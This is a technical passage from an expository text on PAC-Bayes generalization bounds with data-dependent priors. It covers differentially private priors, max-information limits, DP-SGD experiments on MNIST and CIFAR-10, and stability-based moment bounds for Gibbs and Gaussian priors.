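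The learner has to keep the same prior in all rounds for the bound to have only one KL term for Q. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) does this for learners that evaluate a new decision rule on records of decisions made under earlier rules. The divisor in its bound includes the examples from every round, but the prior is fixed before any data arrive.

### What each guarantee costs

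| Method | What the guarantee covers | Divisor | KL terms | Training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way split | any Q, trained on all n examples | n | two | two priors and a posterior |
| Recursive | any final Q, trained on all n examples | n at the first stage, size of the last batch at the final one | one per stage | one short run per stage |
| Subset-trained hypotheses | any weighting of M hypotheses | n−r | one, at most ln M | M small models |
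| Online | the average over n rounds | n | one per example | up to n updates |

Wu and colleagues report that, for neural networks, training with the recursive method takes about as long as running the whole procedure once on all the data, since each stage handles only its own batch. The two-way split roughly doubles the training work, because the two priors together use the sample once and the posterior uses it again. Either method can produce one network trained on all the data, but the bound then has several KL terms or a smaller divisor at the last stage. Avoiding both would require a prior that is trained on all n examples and still tested on them, and then independence can no longer be used to bound the log-moment.

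## Differentially private priors

A prior can depend on the whole sample and still be safe to use if no single example has much influence on it. Such a prior depends mainly on patterns that many examples share, and a fresh sample from D would contain the same patterns. It therefore behaves almost as if it depended on D alone, which the PAC-Bayes theorem allows. In 2018 Dziugaite and Roy made this idea precise using differential privacy, a definition from research on protecting personal data.

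### Limiting the influence of one example

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues developed differential privacy in 2006 to let organizations publish statistics about people without revealing any one person's record. The definition applies to randomized procedures. A procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one example and any set B of possible outputs,

Pr(A(S) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(S′) ∈ B).

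Replacing one example raises the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5% when ε = 0.1, and can multiply it by up to about 2.7 when ε = 1. The condition must hold for every pair of neighboring samples and every set of outputs, however rare.

Here the output is the prior, or something that determines it, such as the weights w₀ at the center of a Gaussian. The procedure that produces it has to be random. If a deterministic rule returned different priors for two neighboring samples, the first sample's prior would have probability 1 of being returned on that sample and 0 on the other, and no ε could satisfy the inequality.

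Anything the learner computes from a private output without using the sample again is also private, so a Gaussian centered at a private w₀ is a private prior. The posterior Q doesn't have to be private. The learner can train it on the sample in any way and compute the empirical risk on all n examples.

### Max-information

Privacy compares two samples that differ in one example. A PAC-Bayes proof needs a comparison between the sample that produced the prior and an entirely fresh one. Dwork and a group of co-authors introduced a suitable measure, max-information, in 2015. Let S′ now be a fresh sample from D, independent of S and of A(S). The max-information between S and A(S), with slack η, is the smallest k for which every event E satisfies

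Pr((S, A(S)) ∈ E) ≤ e^k · Pr((S′, A(S)) ∈ E) + η.

The slack makes a large difference. Suppose a procedure takes 1,000 labels generated by fair coin tosses, flips each label with probability 1/(1+e^ε), and publishes the results. This method, called randomized response in survey research, is ε-differentially private. For ε = 0.1, the flipping probability is 47.5%, so on average 525 published labels agree with the sample, whereas 500 would agree with a fresh sample.

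The most revealing event is that all 1,000 labels agree. It is e^48.8 times as likely for the original sample as for a fresh one, so k is 48.8 with no slack. But this event practically never happens. About 97.5% of the time, at most 556 labels agree, and these outcomes are at most e^4.4 times as likely for the original sample as for a fresh one, so a slack of 0.025 reduces k to about 4.4.

### Transferring the bound to a private prior

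With no slack, max-information limits the log-moment directly. If every event is at most e^k times as likely under dependence as under independence, then the average of any nonnegative quantity is at most e^k times as large. Applied to e^F, this gives

E_S E_(h∼P_S) e^F(h,S) ≤ e^k · E_S E_(h∼P_S) E_S′ e^F(h,S′).

On the right, the prior is independent of the sample S′ that appears in F, so for F = n·kl the average over S′ is at most 2√n. The log-moment is then at most k + ln(2√n), which is k more than the bound for a fixed prior.

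This argument fails when there is slack, because the rare event that the learner sets aside may contain samples on which e^F is as large as 2^n. Such values can dominate the average even when their probability is small. Dziugaite and Roy avoid the problem by transferring the event that the finished bound fails, rather than the log-moment.

For any prior P, let Fail(P) be the set of samples on which some posterior violates the ordinary kl bound at confidence 1−δ₀. If P is fixed, a sample lands in Fail(P) with probability at most δ₀. The same holds for a fresh sample S′ and the prior P_S, since they are independent. The definition of max-information then gives

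Pr(S ∈ Fail(P_S)) ≤ e^k · Pr(S′ ∈ Fail(P_S)) + η ≤ e^k δ₀ + η.

To make the right-hand side equal to δ, set δ₀ = (δ−η)e^(−k). The term ln(2√n/δ₀) in the bound becomes ln(2√n/(δ−η)) + k, so k moves from the probability of failure into the numerator. With η = δ/2, which Dziugaite and Roy found to be practically optimal, every posterior Q satisfies, with probability at least 1−δ,

kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P_S) + k + ln(4√n/δ)] / n.

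The proof uses nothing specific to kl. Rivasplata and colleagues wrote it for a general gap measure F, so the same step converts other PAC-Bayes bounds for fixed priors into bounds for differentially private priors.

### How privacy limits max-information

With no slack, an ε-private procedure has a max-information of at most nε, because n replacements can turn any sample into any other and each replacement changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. For n = 60,000 and ε = 0.1, this limit is 6,000, more than the KL of 5,000 in the earlier MNIST-sized example. With slack η, Dwork's group proved the much smaller limit nε²/2 + ε√(n ln(2/η)/2), which is 336 for the same n and ε with η = 0.025.

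Inserting it gives Theorem 4.2 of Dziugaite and Roy. If an ε-differentially private procedure chooses P_S, then with probability at least 1−δ every Q satisfies

kl(L̂(Q)‖L(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P_S) + ln(4√n/δ)]/n + ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

In *From Privacy to Generalization*, Christoph Lampert, Max Cairney-Leeming and Hossein Zakerinia (2026) reduce the leading term of k from nε²/2 to nε²/8. Their proof also covers weaker forms of privacy, but it simplifies to a short argument for the definition above.

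For a fixed output w, let r_i be the factor by which revealing the ith example changes the probability of w, given the earlier examples and averaged over the later ones. The product of the n factors is the ratio of the joint probability of S and w to the product of their separate probabilities, so k must be an upper bound on the sum of the ln r_i, except with probability η. By differential privacy, replacing the ith example changes r_i by a factor of at most e^ε. Given w and the earlier examples, ln r_i therefore lies in an interval of width ε.

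Let g(t) be the logarithm of the average of r_i^t over draws of the ith example from D. Since r_i averages to 1, g is zero at t = 0 and t = 1. Its second derivative is the variance of log r_i when the draws are reweighted in proportion to r_i^t. This variance is at most ε²/4 because log r_i lies in an interval of width ε. The function g(t) − t(t−1)ε²/8 is therefore concave and zero at 0 and 1, so it is at most zero for t > 1. Setting t = 1+λ gives g(1+λ) ≤ λ(1+λ)ε²/8 for every λ > 0.

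Once w is known, each possible value of the ith example is r_i times as likely as before. The average of r_i^λ under the actual dependence is thus e^g(1+λ), and multiplying the n steps together limits the average of e^(λ Σ ln r_i) to e^(nλ(1+λ)ε²/8). By Markov's inequality, Σ ln r_i is at most n(1+λ)ε²/8 + ln(1/η)/λ except with probability η. The best λ gives

k ≤ nε²/8 + ε√(n ln(1/η)/2).

An interval from −ε to ε would be twice as wide and would give the older nε²/2. Randomized response shows that 1/8 is the right constant for small ε. In the example with 1,000 labels, the average of Σ ln r_i is 1.25, which equals nε²/8.

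The table shows k/n, the term added to the right-hand side of the bound, for n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05. The last two columns give the resulting upper bound on the risk when the empirical risk is 2% and the posterior equals the prior, so that the KL divergence is zero.

| ε | k/n, 2018 | k/n, 2026 | Limit on risk, 2018 | Limit on risk, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 3.9% | 3.0% |
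| 0.3 | 0.047 | 0.013 | 9.5% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 45% | 18% |

At ε = 0.1, the penalty for using a private prior is small enough that the prior can still improve the bound. If a private prior reduced the KL from 5,000 to 500, the risk bound would fall from 13.4% to 5.3% with the 2018 constant and 4.7% with the new one. A prior trained on half the sample, with the same KL of 500, gave 5.7%. At ε = 1, the 2018 bound is poor even if the KL is zero. Dziugaite and Roy describe the choice of ε as a balance, since a smaller ε reduces the penalty but requires a noisier prior, which increases the KL. They expect the best value to be well below 1 and warn that this much privacy can be hard to achieve.

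### Drawing the center from a Gibbs distribution

The learner still needs a private procedure that finds good weights. A standard choice is the exponential mechanism of Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar (2007), which draws one hypothesis from a Gibbs distribution. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes L̂(h) by at most 1/n and the Gibbs weight e^(−βL̂(h)) by a factor of at most e^(β/n). The normalizing constant also changes by a factor of at most e^(β/n), so the probability of any output changes by a factor of at most e^(2β/n). One draw is therefore private with ε = 2β/n.

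For n = 60,000 and ε = 0.1, the inverse temperature β can be at most 3,000. At this β, the training error of a model with empirical dimension 1,000 in Catoni's sense can be 33 percentage points above the lowest attainable error. A predictor drawn privately from a complicated model may therefore do little better than guessing.

Substituting ε = 2β/n into the new limit on k gives β²/(2n) + β√(2 ln(1/η)/n). With the 2018 constant, the leading term is 2β²/n, four times as large. Apart from the logarithm, the new limit is the same as the one that Lever and co-authors proved for the KL between two Gibbs distributions. Choosing the center privately at inverse temperature β therefore adds about as much to the bound as their limit adds for a posterior at that β. The advantage is that the learner can then train the posterior from the private center at a much larger β, and the bound includes the actual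 KL instead of a worst-case limit on it.

The privacy guarantee here covers one draw from the Gibbs distribution, not the whole distribution. Rivasplata and colleagues use the whole distribution as the prior and state a bound with the smaller penalty, of order nε². The argument without slack supports the larger penalty nε = 2β, because it involves only the sample and one hypothesis drawn from P_S. But the event Fail(P_S) depends on the entire prior, and the approximate max-information of a single draw doesn't bound the probability of that event. Their paper does warn that the max-information between a sample and its own prior needs a careful definition. A small penalty for the whole Gibbs distribution requires a direct bound on its log-moment.

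### Langevin sampling is only approximate

Nobody can sample exactly from the Gibbs distribution of a neural network, so Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a version of gradient descent that adds Gaussian noise to every step. Under suitable conditions, the distribution of the weights approaches the Gibbs distribution as the number of steps grows, but after any finite number of steps it is only an approximation.

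A procedure isn't necessarily private just because neighboring samples produce similar outputs. For example, if a procedure always outputs the weight 0 on one sample and 0.000001 on a neighboring sample, the outputs are almost identical, but the procedure isn't private for any ε because neither sample can produce the other's output. Earlier work had shown that Langevin dynamics satisfies a weaker form of privacy, but Dziugaite and Roy considered the resulting trade-off between privacy and accuracy too poor to use.

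Their solution relies on the fact that a small shift in the center of a Gaussian prior changes the KL only a little. Let w be the output of the Langevin algorithm and w* an exact draw from the Gibbs distribution, on the same sample. The theorem applies to the prior P_w*, which is private but which nobody can compute. For Gaussians with standard deviation σ in every direction,

KL(Q‖P_w*) ≤ KL(Q‖P_w) + ‖w−w*‖²/(2σ²) + ‖w−w*‖ · E_Q‖v−w‖/σ²,

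where v is a draw from Q. The learner can compute the first term on the right and needs only an upper limit on the distance between w and w*. The 2-Wasserstein distance supplies one. It measures how far apart two distributions are when each draw from one is paired with a draw from the other as closely as possible. If it is small, then w and w* can be paired so that they are close with high probability. The output w itself need not be private at all.

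One step in the published version of this argument needs correcting. For a Gibbs posterior with inverse temperature β and a loss of range Δ, the paper bounds E_Q‖v−w‖/σ by √(2βΔ) + √(2/π). This bound holds only for a single weight. At β = 0, the posterior equals the prior, and with d weights an average draw lies about √d standard deviations from the center. Replacing √(2/π) with √d gives a valid bound. With a million weights, β = 1,000, Δ = 4 and centers 0.1 standard deviations apart, this raises the correction to the KL from about 9 to about 109, which is still small compared with n = 50,000.

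A more serious gap is that the argument requires a known bound on the Wasserstein distance after a given number of steps. Dziugaite and Roy assume that the algorithm can reach any desired distance in a number of steps that grows polynomially as the distance shrinks. Related results exist under technical conditions on the loss, but the hidden constants may grow exponentially with β. The required number of steps also grows quickly as the allowed probability of failure decreases. For a real network, nobody can check how close the algorithm has come, and Dziugaite and Roy acknowledge that they couldn't measure convergence in their experiments. The theorem therefore covers an idealized run, and the reported numbers rest on the assumption that the actual run was close enough.

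### The experiments of 2018

Dziugaite and Roy trained in two stages. First they ran Langevin dynamics at a low inverse temperature β₁ and centered a Gaussian prior on the resulting weights. Then they raised the inverse temperature to β₂ and continued training toward a Gibbs posterior built on that prior. Only β₁ affects the privacy penalty. Their training loss, cross-entropy, has no upper limit, so they modified the network's probabilities to keep it between 0 and 4. This makes ε four times as large, or 8β₁/n.

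Their main comparison used an artificial problem with 50 training examples, four input coordinates and labels set by a linear rule. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units. As β₂ grew, the Lever bound became vacuous at about the point where the same network began to overfit random labels. The bound with a private prior, at β₁ = 1, kept following the error past that point and became loose only at very high β₂.

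The MNIST experiment used 50,000 training images, a larger network and β₁ = 1,000. This gives ε = 0.16 and, at 95% confidence, a penalty of about 0.014 on the kl scale. The table shows the results for four values of β₂. The paper prints the last test error as "4", presumably meaning 4%.

| β₂ | Test error | Bound with private prior | Lever bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 12% | 21% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 7% | 35% | 100% |
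| 100,000 | 6% | 65% | 100% |
| 300,000 | 4% | 100% | 100% |

The private prior gives the better bound wherever the two differ, but its bound gets worse as the predictor improves. Much of this comes from the way they estimated the KL. For a Gibbs posterior,

KL(Q‖P) = −βL̂(Q) − ln Z,

where L̂ is here the training loss and Z is the average of e^(−βL̂(h)) over hypotheses drawn from the prior. They replaced the first term by zero, which can only increase the result, and estimated Z from 100,000 draws. The rare draws with a very low loss dominate this average, and in a space with so many weights a random draw almost never finds one. The estimate of −ln Z can't fall below β times the lowest loss among the draws. If that loss were 0.3 and β₂ were 100,000, the estimated KL would be at least 30,000, whatever its true value.

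These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that a prior trained on the whole sample could give a useful bound where a worst-case limit on the KL could not, but they didn't establish a guarantee for any algorithm that anyone had run.

### Approximate and Rényi privacy

People usually train networks privately with DP-SGD, a noisy, clipped form of gradient descent. At each step, the algorithm computes a separate gradient for every example in a batch and shortens any gradient longer than a clipping length ζ to length ζ, which limits the influence of any one example. It then sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σζ to each coordinate to hide the remaining influence. The number σ is called the noise multiplier.

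This algorithm doesn't satisfy the original definition of privacy for any ε. Changing an example shifts the center of the Gaussian noise, and the ratio between two shifted Gaussian densities grows without limit in the tails. Approximate differential privacy allows for such rare outputs with an additional term:

Pr(A(S) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(S′) ∈ B) + δ_DP.

*From Privacy to Generalization* contains the first limit on max-information under this definition that has explicit constants and leaves the parameters free. An earlier result from 2016 covered only certain combinations of ε, δ_DP and η, and its focus was on growth rates. The new limit requires η > n·δ_DP. With η₀ = η − n·δ_DP, it is

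k ≤ nε²/8 + ε√(n ln(1/η₀)/2) + c·n·δ_DP/η₀,

where c is slightly above 1 when ε is small and n is large. As δ_DP goes to zero, the formula becomes the one for pure privacy.

The condition on η is unavoidable, and a simple procedure proves it. With probability n·δ_DP, the procedure picks one of the n examples at random and publishes it together with its position. Otherwise it publishes nothing. Each example has only a δ_DP chance of appearing, so the procedure is private with ε = 0. Consider the event that the published example matches the one at that position in the sample. For the original sample, this event has probability n·δ_DP. For a fresh sample, with M equally likely values for each example, it has probability n·δ_DP/M. The definition of max-information then requires

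e^k ≥ M(1 − η/(n·δ_DP)).

If η is smaller than n·δ_DP, the right-hand side grows without limit as M increases, so no finite bound on k can depend only on n, ε, δ_DP and η. For n = 60,000 and η = 0.025, δ_DP must be below about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Even δ_DP = 10⁻⁵ gives no guarantee, because n·δ_DP is then 0.6.

This result shows a limitation of max-information, but it does not show that the prior is harmful. A prior that encodes one example exactly would barely affect a PAC-Bayes bound. Max-information rises so sharply because it covers every event, including events unrelated to the gap between risk and empirical risk.

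Rényi differential privacy avoids the restriction on η. Pure privacy limits the largest ratio between the probabilities that two neighboring samples give to an output. Rényi privacy limits an average of that ratio raised to a power α > 1. Gaussian noise satisfies it because the extreme ratios occur too rarely to dominate the average. If ε_α is the limit on the corresponding Rényi divergence, the paper proves that for every η between 0 and 1

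k ≤ v + 2√(v ln(2/η)) + ln(2/η)/(α−1), with v = (n/8)·(ε_α + ln(8/η)/(α−1))².

For small ε_α and large α, the leading term is again n/8 times the square of the privacy parameter.

Using the exact form of the noise often gives smaller values of k. In the simplest case, the learner trains a model without noise and adds Gaussian noise once at the end. This requires a known limit on how far one example can move the trained weights. Such a limit is known for regularized logistic regression but generally not for deep networks. If the noise is σ times that limit, k depends only on n/σ² and η. For n = 60,000 and η = 0.025, the paper's formula gives a k of about 17 at σ = 100 and about 1,270 at σ = 10. A separate result covers DP-SGD when it uses each example only once.

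### Priors trained by noisy gradient descent

Lampert and co-authors tested these limits on MNIST with the fully connected architecture that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used, which has about 1.2 million weights. They trained a network with DP-SGD on all 60,000 images, centered a Gaussian prior on it, and then trained a posterior on the same images by minimizing the bound. One version of DP-SGD went through the images once, in batches of 5,000. Another made one or more passes and chose each batch at random. Random batches improve privacy because an outsider doesn't know which examples a step used. The table also includes a data-free prior with random weights.

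| Prior | k | Training error of the private network | Training error of the posterior | Bound for the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free | – | – | 10.4% | 32.5% |
| DP-SGD, one pass | 1,381 | 23.8% | 16.3% | 27.3% |
| DP-SGD, random batches | 1,224 | 16.4% | 14.4% | 23.3% |

The data-free prior gives the lowest training error, but its KL of about 8,100 makes its bound the worst. With the better private prior, the KL is only about 260, so k = 1,224 makes up most of the numerator. Since the prior is private, the learner can also skip the second stage and bound the risk of the private network itself, with no KL term. This bound is 24.8%, only 1.5 percentage points worse than the bound for the trained posterior.

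The private networks perform poorly because the noise is so strong. The reported k for one pass matches a clipping length of 0.1 and a noise multiplier of 10. With these settings, the sum of 5,000 clipped gradients has length at most 500, while the noise vector, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 1.2 million coordinates, has length about 1,095. Training works only because the noise points in a new random direction at each step, while the gradients point in partly similar directions from one step to the next.

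On CIFAR-10, they used 50,000 training images and three convolutional networks.

| Weights | Bound, data-free prior | k | Training error, private prior | Bound, private prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,946 | 73.8% | 757 | 53.4% | 71.6% |
| 5.9 million | vacuous | 342 | 62.9% | 78.2% |
| 13.2 million | vacuous | 757 | 64.8% | 75.7% |

The main advance is in the last two rows, which give what are, to the authors' knowledge, the first non-vacuous bounds for networks of this size that use neither compression nor data splitting and that cover the algorithm as they ran it. These rows also illustrate the balance that Dziugaite and Roy described. The middle network had a more private prior and a KL of about 2,700, while the largest had a less private prior and a KL of about 670.

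These bounds are weak guarantees, however. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had certified an error of 18.1% for a 15-layer network on CIFAR-10 using a prior trained on part of the data, compared with 75.7% for these bounds. On MNIST the figures are 2.8% and 23.3%. A learner who only wants a tight guarantee does much better by splitting the sample, because counting every example in the empirical risk doesn't make up for the noise that privacy requires.

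The paper warns practitioners against using the bounds as a guide, because bounds that hold for every data distribution and every private algorithm are often loose. The results also suggest that more data alone won't help. If ε stays fixed, k grows in proportion to n, so k/n never falls below ε²/8. With ε = 1, even a predictor that makes no errors on an unlimited sample can't get a bound below about 11.8%. To improve the bound, the learner has to strengthen privacy as the sample grows. A larger sample makes this easier, because the gradients of more examples can outweigh more noise, but the paper leaves a formal study of this effect to future work.

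## Bounding the log-moment of a stable prior directly

A PAC-Bayes bound requires only an upper limit on the log-moment for one gap measure F, which is a much weaker condition than a limit on max-information. If replacing a single training example changes the prior only slightly, one can prove the log-moment limit directly, without a fresh sample or a slack probability.

### What has to be stable

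Algorithmic stability measures how much replacing one of the n training examples changes the result of training. In Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff's classical definition from 2002, an algorithm is γ-uniformly stable if such a replacement changes the trained predictor's loss on any test example by at most γ. They showed that, for losses between 0 and 1, the gap between risk and empirical risk is then of order (√n·γ + 1/√n)·√ln(1/δ).

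*Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) traces the improvements since then and reduces the bound on the gap to order γ ln(1/δ) + √(ln(1/δ)/n), the best possible rate at a fixed confidence level. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) extends this kind of result to gradients. The constants are still too large for numerical guarantees. The first paper bounds the root-mean-square gap by 66γ + 2/√n, which is vacuous unless γ is below about 1.5%.

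Uniform stability also suits smooth losses better than error rates. If an input lies close to a classifier's decision boundary, a tiny change in the weights can make a correct answer wrong, which raises the loss from 0 to 1. But a small shift in a distribution over weights changes a randomized predictor's average error only a little. PAC-Bayes arguments therefore use the stability of the weights or of the distribution.

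If an algorithm outputs a weight vector A(S), its output sensitivity c_A is the greatest distance A(S) can move when one example in S is replaced. If it outputs a distribution, the corresponding quantity is the most that replacing one example can change the log-density at any hypothesis.

### A prior centered on the expected weights

Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues (2018), in *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors*, used output sensitivity without changing the standard proof. Their posterior is a Gaussian of width σ centered on the trained weights A(S). Their prior is a Gaussian of the same width centered on E[A(S)], the average of the trained weights over all possible samples. This average depends only on D, so the usual limit on the log-moment applies, and the learner needs only an upper limit on

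KL(Q‖P) = ‖A(S) − E[A(S)]‖² / (2σ²).

Stability supplies that limit. Imagine revealing the examples one at a time and updating the expected value of A(S) after each. Every update moves the expectation by at most c_A, and the moves are uncorrelated, so their average squared lengths add up to at most n·c_A². The trained weights therefore lie within about √n·c_A of their expectation, whereas n moves in the same direction could have covered a distance of n·c_A. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent examples, turns this into a statement with high probability. With probability at least 1−δ, the distance is at most

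r = √n·c_A·(1 + √(ln(1/δ)/2)).

Replacing the KL term in the kl bound with r²/(2σ²) gives a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1−2δ, since either the distance limit or the PAC-Bayes bound may fail.

Support vector machines choose the weights w that minimize (α/2)‖w‖² plus the average training loss, where α sets the strength of regularization. If every input has length at most 1, their output sensitivity c_A is at most 2/(αn). For n = 10,000 and α = 0.1, c_A is at most 0.002. With δ = 0.025 for each of the two statements, the trained weights lie within 0.47 of their expectation, and for σ = 0.1 the KL is at most 11.1. If the trained weight vector has length 2, a prior centered at zero gives a KL of 200. At an empirical risk of 5%, the risk bound is 6.7% with the new prior and 10.8% with the prior centered at zero. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound for the same machine would add about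 50 percentage points to its training loss.

In experiments on data sets of 768 and 7,200 examples, the older stability bounds were trivial at nearly every setting. On the smaller set, when regularization was strong, the new bound was usually better than the bound with a prior centered at zero. On the larger set, it was better only in a narrow range of settings. Rivasplata and colleagues believed it was the first stability-based bound to give nontrivial values.

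The bound loosens quickly as regularization weakens. Practitioners usually set the parameter C = 1/(αn), and the KL limit divided by n is then (2C²/σ²)(1 + √(ln(1/δ)/2))². If C is fixed, this term doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

### The first moment bound for an empirical Gibbs prior

In the 2018 work the prior still depended only on D. Two years later, Rivasplata and colleagues took the prior from the sample itself. As P_S they used the Gibbs distribution built from the training error, with inverse temperature β. For F = √n(L − L̂) and losses between 0 and 1, they obtained

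log-moment ≤ 2(1 + 2β/√n) + ln(1+√e).

The last term, about 0.97, comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to a hypothesis drawn independently of the sample. The rest of the proof bounds g, the average gap under a version of the Gibbs distribution that gives extra weight to large gaps. Because all examples have the same distribution, g is also the average increase in the loss on a training example when a fresh example replaces it in the sample.

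Let K be the KL divergence between the distributions before and after the replacement. The average of a loss between 0 and 1 changes little when the two distributions are close, which gives g ≤ √(2K). The distributions differ only through the losses on the two examples involved, which gives K ≤ (1/√n + 2β/n)g on average. Together, these bounds give g² ≤ 2(1/√n + 2β/n)g, so g is at most 2(1/√n + 2β/n). Multiplying by √n gives the first term of the bound.

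If the posterior equals the prior, the KL term vanishes and the general inequality gives

L(P_S) − L̂(P_S) ≤ 4β/n + [2 + ln((1+√e)/δ)]/√n.

With n = 10,000, β = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.46.

### Subtracting the average log-density

Maurer found a shorter and more general argument in 2024. It applies to any prior with a density of the form

P_S(h) = e^H(h,S) / Z(S)

relative to a fixed base measure π. The function H, which physicists call a Hamiltonian, says how strongly the sample favors h, and Z(S) is the normalizer that makes the total probability one. For a Gibbs prior, H is −βL̂(h). One could also subtract a penalty for hypotheses that are slow to run. Such a penalty doesn't depend on the sample, so it doesn't affect stability.

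Writing the density into the exponent moves the prior's dependence on S into the function being averaged:

E_S E_(h∼P_S) e^F(h,S) = ∫ E_S exp(F(h,S) + ln P_S(h)) dπ(h).

The outer average is now over π, which is fixed, so the inner average treats h as a fixed hypothesis and the examples are again independent. But ln P_S(h) can be large for some hypotheses, and its exponential with it. Let m(h) be the average of ln P_S(h) over samples. Subtracting m(h) in the exponent and multiplying by e^m(h) outside leaves the value unchanged:

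∫ e^m(h) · E_S exp(F(h,S) + ln P_S(h) − m(h)) dπ(h).

The factor e^m(h) is the geometric mean of the density P_S(h) over samples. By Jensen's inequality, it is at most the arithmetic mean, E_S[P_S(h)]. This arithmetic mean is the density of the average prior, so its integral over all hypotheses is one. The whole expression is therefore an average of the inner factor, or less, and can't exceed that factor's largest value:

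log-moment ≤ max over h of ln E_S exp(F(h,S) + ln P_S(h) − m(h)).

For F = λ(L − L̂), with λ > 0 chosen in advance, F averages to zero for every fixed h, so the exponent is a function of independent examples minus its own average. If replacing one example changes such a function by at most a, the logarithm of the average of its exponential is at most na²/8. We can prove this by revealing the examples one at a time and applying Hoeffding's inequality at each step, where the conditional average can vary over an interval of width at most a.

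We still have to find a. With losses between 0 and b, replacing one example changes L̂(h) by at most b/n and F by at most λb/n. Suppose the replacement changes H(h,S) by at most c for every h. The normalizer also changes, and the ratio Z(S′)/Z(S) is the average of e^(H(h,S′) − H(h,S)) under P_S, so it lies between e^(−c) and e^c. Since ln P_S(h) = H(h,S) − ln Z(S), the log-density changes by at most 2c.

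Both changes can occur at once. Suppose a new example lowers H by c for one rare hypothesis and raises it by c for all the others. The rare hypothesis loses a factor of e^c in its own weight, and almost another e^c because the total weight of its competitors has risen. Adding the changes in F and in the log-density gives a = λb/n + 2c, and hence

log-moment ≤ (n/8)(λb/n + 2c)².

When c = 0, this is the Hoeffding limit for a fixed prior. For b = 1, the general inequality now gives, with probability at least 1−δ and for every Q,

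L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + c/2 + [KL(Q‖P_S) + nc²/2 + ln(1/δ)]/λ.

Compared with Catoni's early bound for a fixed prior, the prior's dependence on the sample adds c/2 to the risk and nc²/2 to the KL. For a Gibbs prior with β = 1,000 on a sample of 60,000, replacing one example changes H = −βL̂ by at most β/n, so c is 1/60. This adds 0.8 percentage points to the risk and 8.3 to the KL. If this prior reduced the KL from 5,000 to 500, the bound on the gap would fall from 20.4 to 7.4 percentage points, with the best λ in each case. A fixed prior with a KL of 500 would give 6.5 points.

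The 2020 result is correct, but its proof applies an inequality for probability distributions to weighted measures whose total need not be one on every sample. Maurer's limit also repairs this proof. For β ≥ √n/2, taking λ = 2β in Maurer's limit and then lowering λ to √n by Jensen's inequality bounds the log-moment by β/√n, a quarter of the β term in the 2020 bound. For smaller β, Maurer's limit at λ = √n is at most 1/2.

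### The gap of a Gibbs predictor

If the learner predicts with the Gibbs distribution itself, the KL term is zero. Choosing the best λ then gives

L − L̂ ≤ β/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

This bound holds both for the average over the distribution and for a single hypothesis that the learner draws once and keeps. With n = 10,000, β = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.11, compared with 0.46 for the 2020 bound.

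Some of the improvement over cruder methods comes from stability. For comparison, Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, derives a bound with the base measure as a fixed prior. With losses between 0 and 1, the log-density of a Gibbs distribution relative to its base measure is at most β, so kl(L̂‖L) is at most (β + ln(2√n/δ))/n. Pinsker's inequality then gives a gap of order √(β/n), whereas stability gives one of order β/n.

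The table shows limits on the gap, in percentage points, for n = 10,000 and 95% confidence. The last row gives the actual average gap in the earlier example where the labels are coin flips and the hypotheses are all possible labelings.

| Method | β = 100 | β = 1,000 | β = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base measure as the prior | 7.4 | 22.5 | 70.7 |
| Gibbs prior, Rivasplata and colleagues | 10.0 | 46.0 | vacuous |
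| Gibbs prior, Maurer | 2.2 | 11.2 | vacuous |
| Lever and co-authors | 2.5 | 7.0 | 52.0 |
| Actual gap with coin-flip labels | 0.25 | 2.5 | 23.1 |

Maurer's bound is the best of these at β = 100. At β = 1,000, the older bound of Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor, in the form derived earlier, is tighter because its leading term is β/(2n). However, it covers only the average over the Gibbs distribution, not over other posteriors. The advantage of the 2024 method lies more in its generality than in its constants.

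Maurer also gives a version that tightens when the training error is small:

L − L̂ ≤ 2√(L̂·B) + 5B, with B = β²/n² + ln(1/δ)/n.

At β = 1,000, this limits the gap to 9.7 points if the training error is 5%, and to 5.2 points if it is zero. The kl bound of Lever and co-authors also tightens, to 3.7 and 1.0 points respectively. Maurer's proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to split the exponential average into one factor for the gap and one for the log-density. It then bounds the first factor with a sharper inequality for hypotheses with low variance.

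Once β reaches n, the bound β/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) exceeds 1 and is vacuous. Maurer thinks the method is unlikely to extend to larger β without very strong assumptions. Later work on β above n uses the training errors at lower values of β.

### A Gaussian prior centered on the trained weights

Most priors that work for networks are Gaussians centered on trained weights, and the bounded-difference argument does not cover them. For P_S centered on A(S), H is −‖h − A(S)‖²/(2σ²). Moving the center a little changes H by an amount that grows with the distance of h from the center, so no finite c bounds the change for every h. For the same reason, Gaussian noise does not satisfy pure differential privacy.

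A density proportional to exp(−‖h − A(S)‖/σ) avoids the problem, since moving the center by c_A changes the exponent by at most c_A/σ. But with d weights, a typical draw lies about dσ from the center, compared with √d·σ for a Gaussian. For a network with a million weights, σ would have to be a thousand times smaller than the Gaussian's to keep the perturbation the same size, which makes c_A/σ a thousand times larger.

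For the Gaussian, Maurer returns to the prior of 2018. Let P̄ be the Gaussian of width σ centered on E[A(S)]. Gaussians of equal width have the same normalizer, so Z plays no part. Averaging over P_S is the same as averaging over P̄ with weights R = P_S(h)/P̄(h), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

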